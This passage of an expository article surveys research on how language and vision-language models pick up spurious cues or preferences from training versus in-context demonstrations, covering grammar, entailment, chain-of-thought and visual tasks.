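Language models showed a similar weakness in an older study of grammar. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models up to eight examples of statements turned into questions. "The dogs near my house have eaten" becomes "Have the dogs near my house eaten?" A model could learn to move either the main auxiliary verb or the first one, because "have" is both.

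The two rules produce different questions from "My dogs that have eaten haven't slept". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Haven't my dogs that have eaten slept?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Have my dogs that eaten haven't slept?" The demonstrations contain no exception like the red square, so only a preference from training can lead the model to choose the grammatical rule.

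Eight of the ten models learned to handle sentences like the demonstrations, but their accuracy on sentences unlike them varied widely. Size did not explain the differences, but models trained on more code tended to do better. In many errors, the models followed a third rule and moved whichever auxiliary was not negative. Half of the verbs in the demonstrations were negative, so the models probably learned this rule in training rather than from the demonstrations.

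Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. "The actor near the doctor danced" contains the words "the doctor danced" but doesn't imply that the doctor danced. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the second sentence followed, but only 64% of the time when it didn't. When GPT-4 used a chain of thought that identified the parts of each sentence, its accuracy on the cases where the second sentence didn't follow fell to 58%. Accuracy on these cases fell for eight of the ten models, in one case from 82% to 2%. The chains of thought were short and followed a format the researchers had written, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

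*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which feature GPT-3 models use when two features predict the labels equally well. The models strongly preferred sentiment to superficial features such as punctuation. Instructions or more meaningful labels could often change a preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. A model may therefore ignore a spurious cue only because training favoured the other feature, and may rely on the cue and fail when training favoured it.

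More recent work shows that written reasoning doesn't always prevent the problem. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted shortcuts in training data, then tested models on cases where the shortcuts no longer predicted the answer. Models that used a chain of thought often still gave the shortcut's answer. In one case, the shortcut was whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position in the written steps, so the reasoning supplied the cue. But these shortcuts came from training, not from examples in a prompt.

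Demonstrations can also correct a model's reliance on a cue learned in training. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can give the usual answer even when a picture shows something unusual. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations to direct models to the visual evidence in five kinds of task. On pictures that conflicted with what the models had learned to expect, accuracy rose by 27.2% for Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1% for the smaller Qwen3-VL 32B, but it barely changed on ordinary pictures. The demonstrations shifted attention towards the relevant parts of the picture, but they helped little when a model lacked the visual ability the task required.

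That result compares well with fine-tuning in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tested 15 vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen but reduced their overall performance. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show which method is better in general.

The choice of demonstrations probably matters too. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) selects examples for each question, including counterfactual ones. Blue circles labelled A and red squares labelled B would be useful additions to the coloured objects. Adding eight of these to the original ten demonstrations would make the colour rule right for only 9 of 18, no better than guessing, while shape would still predict every label.
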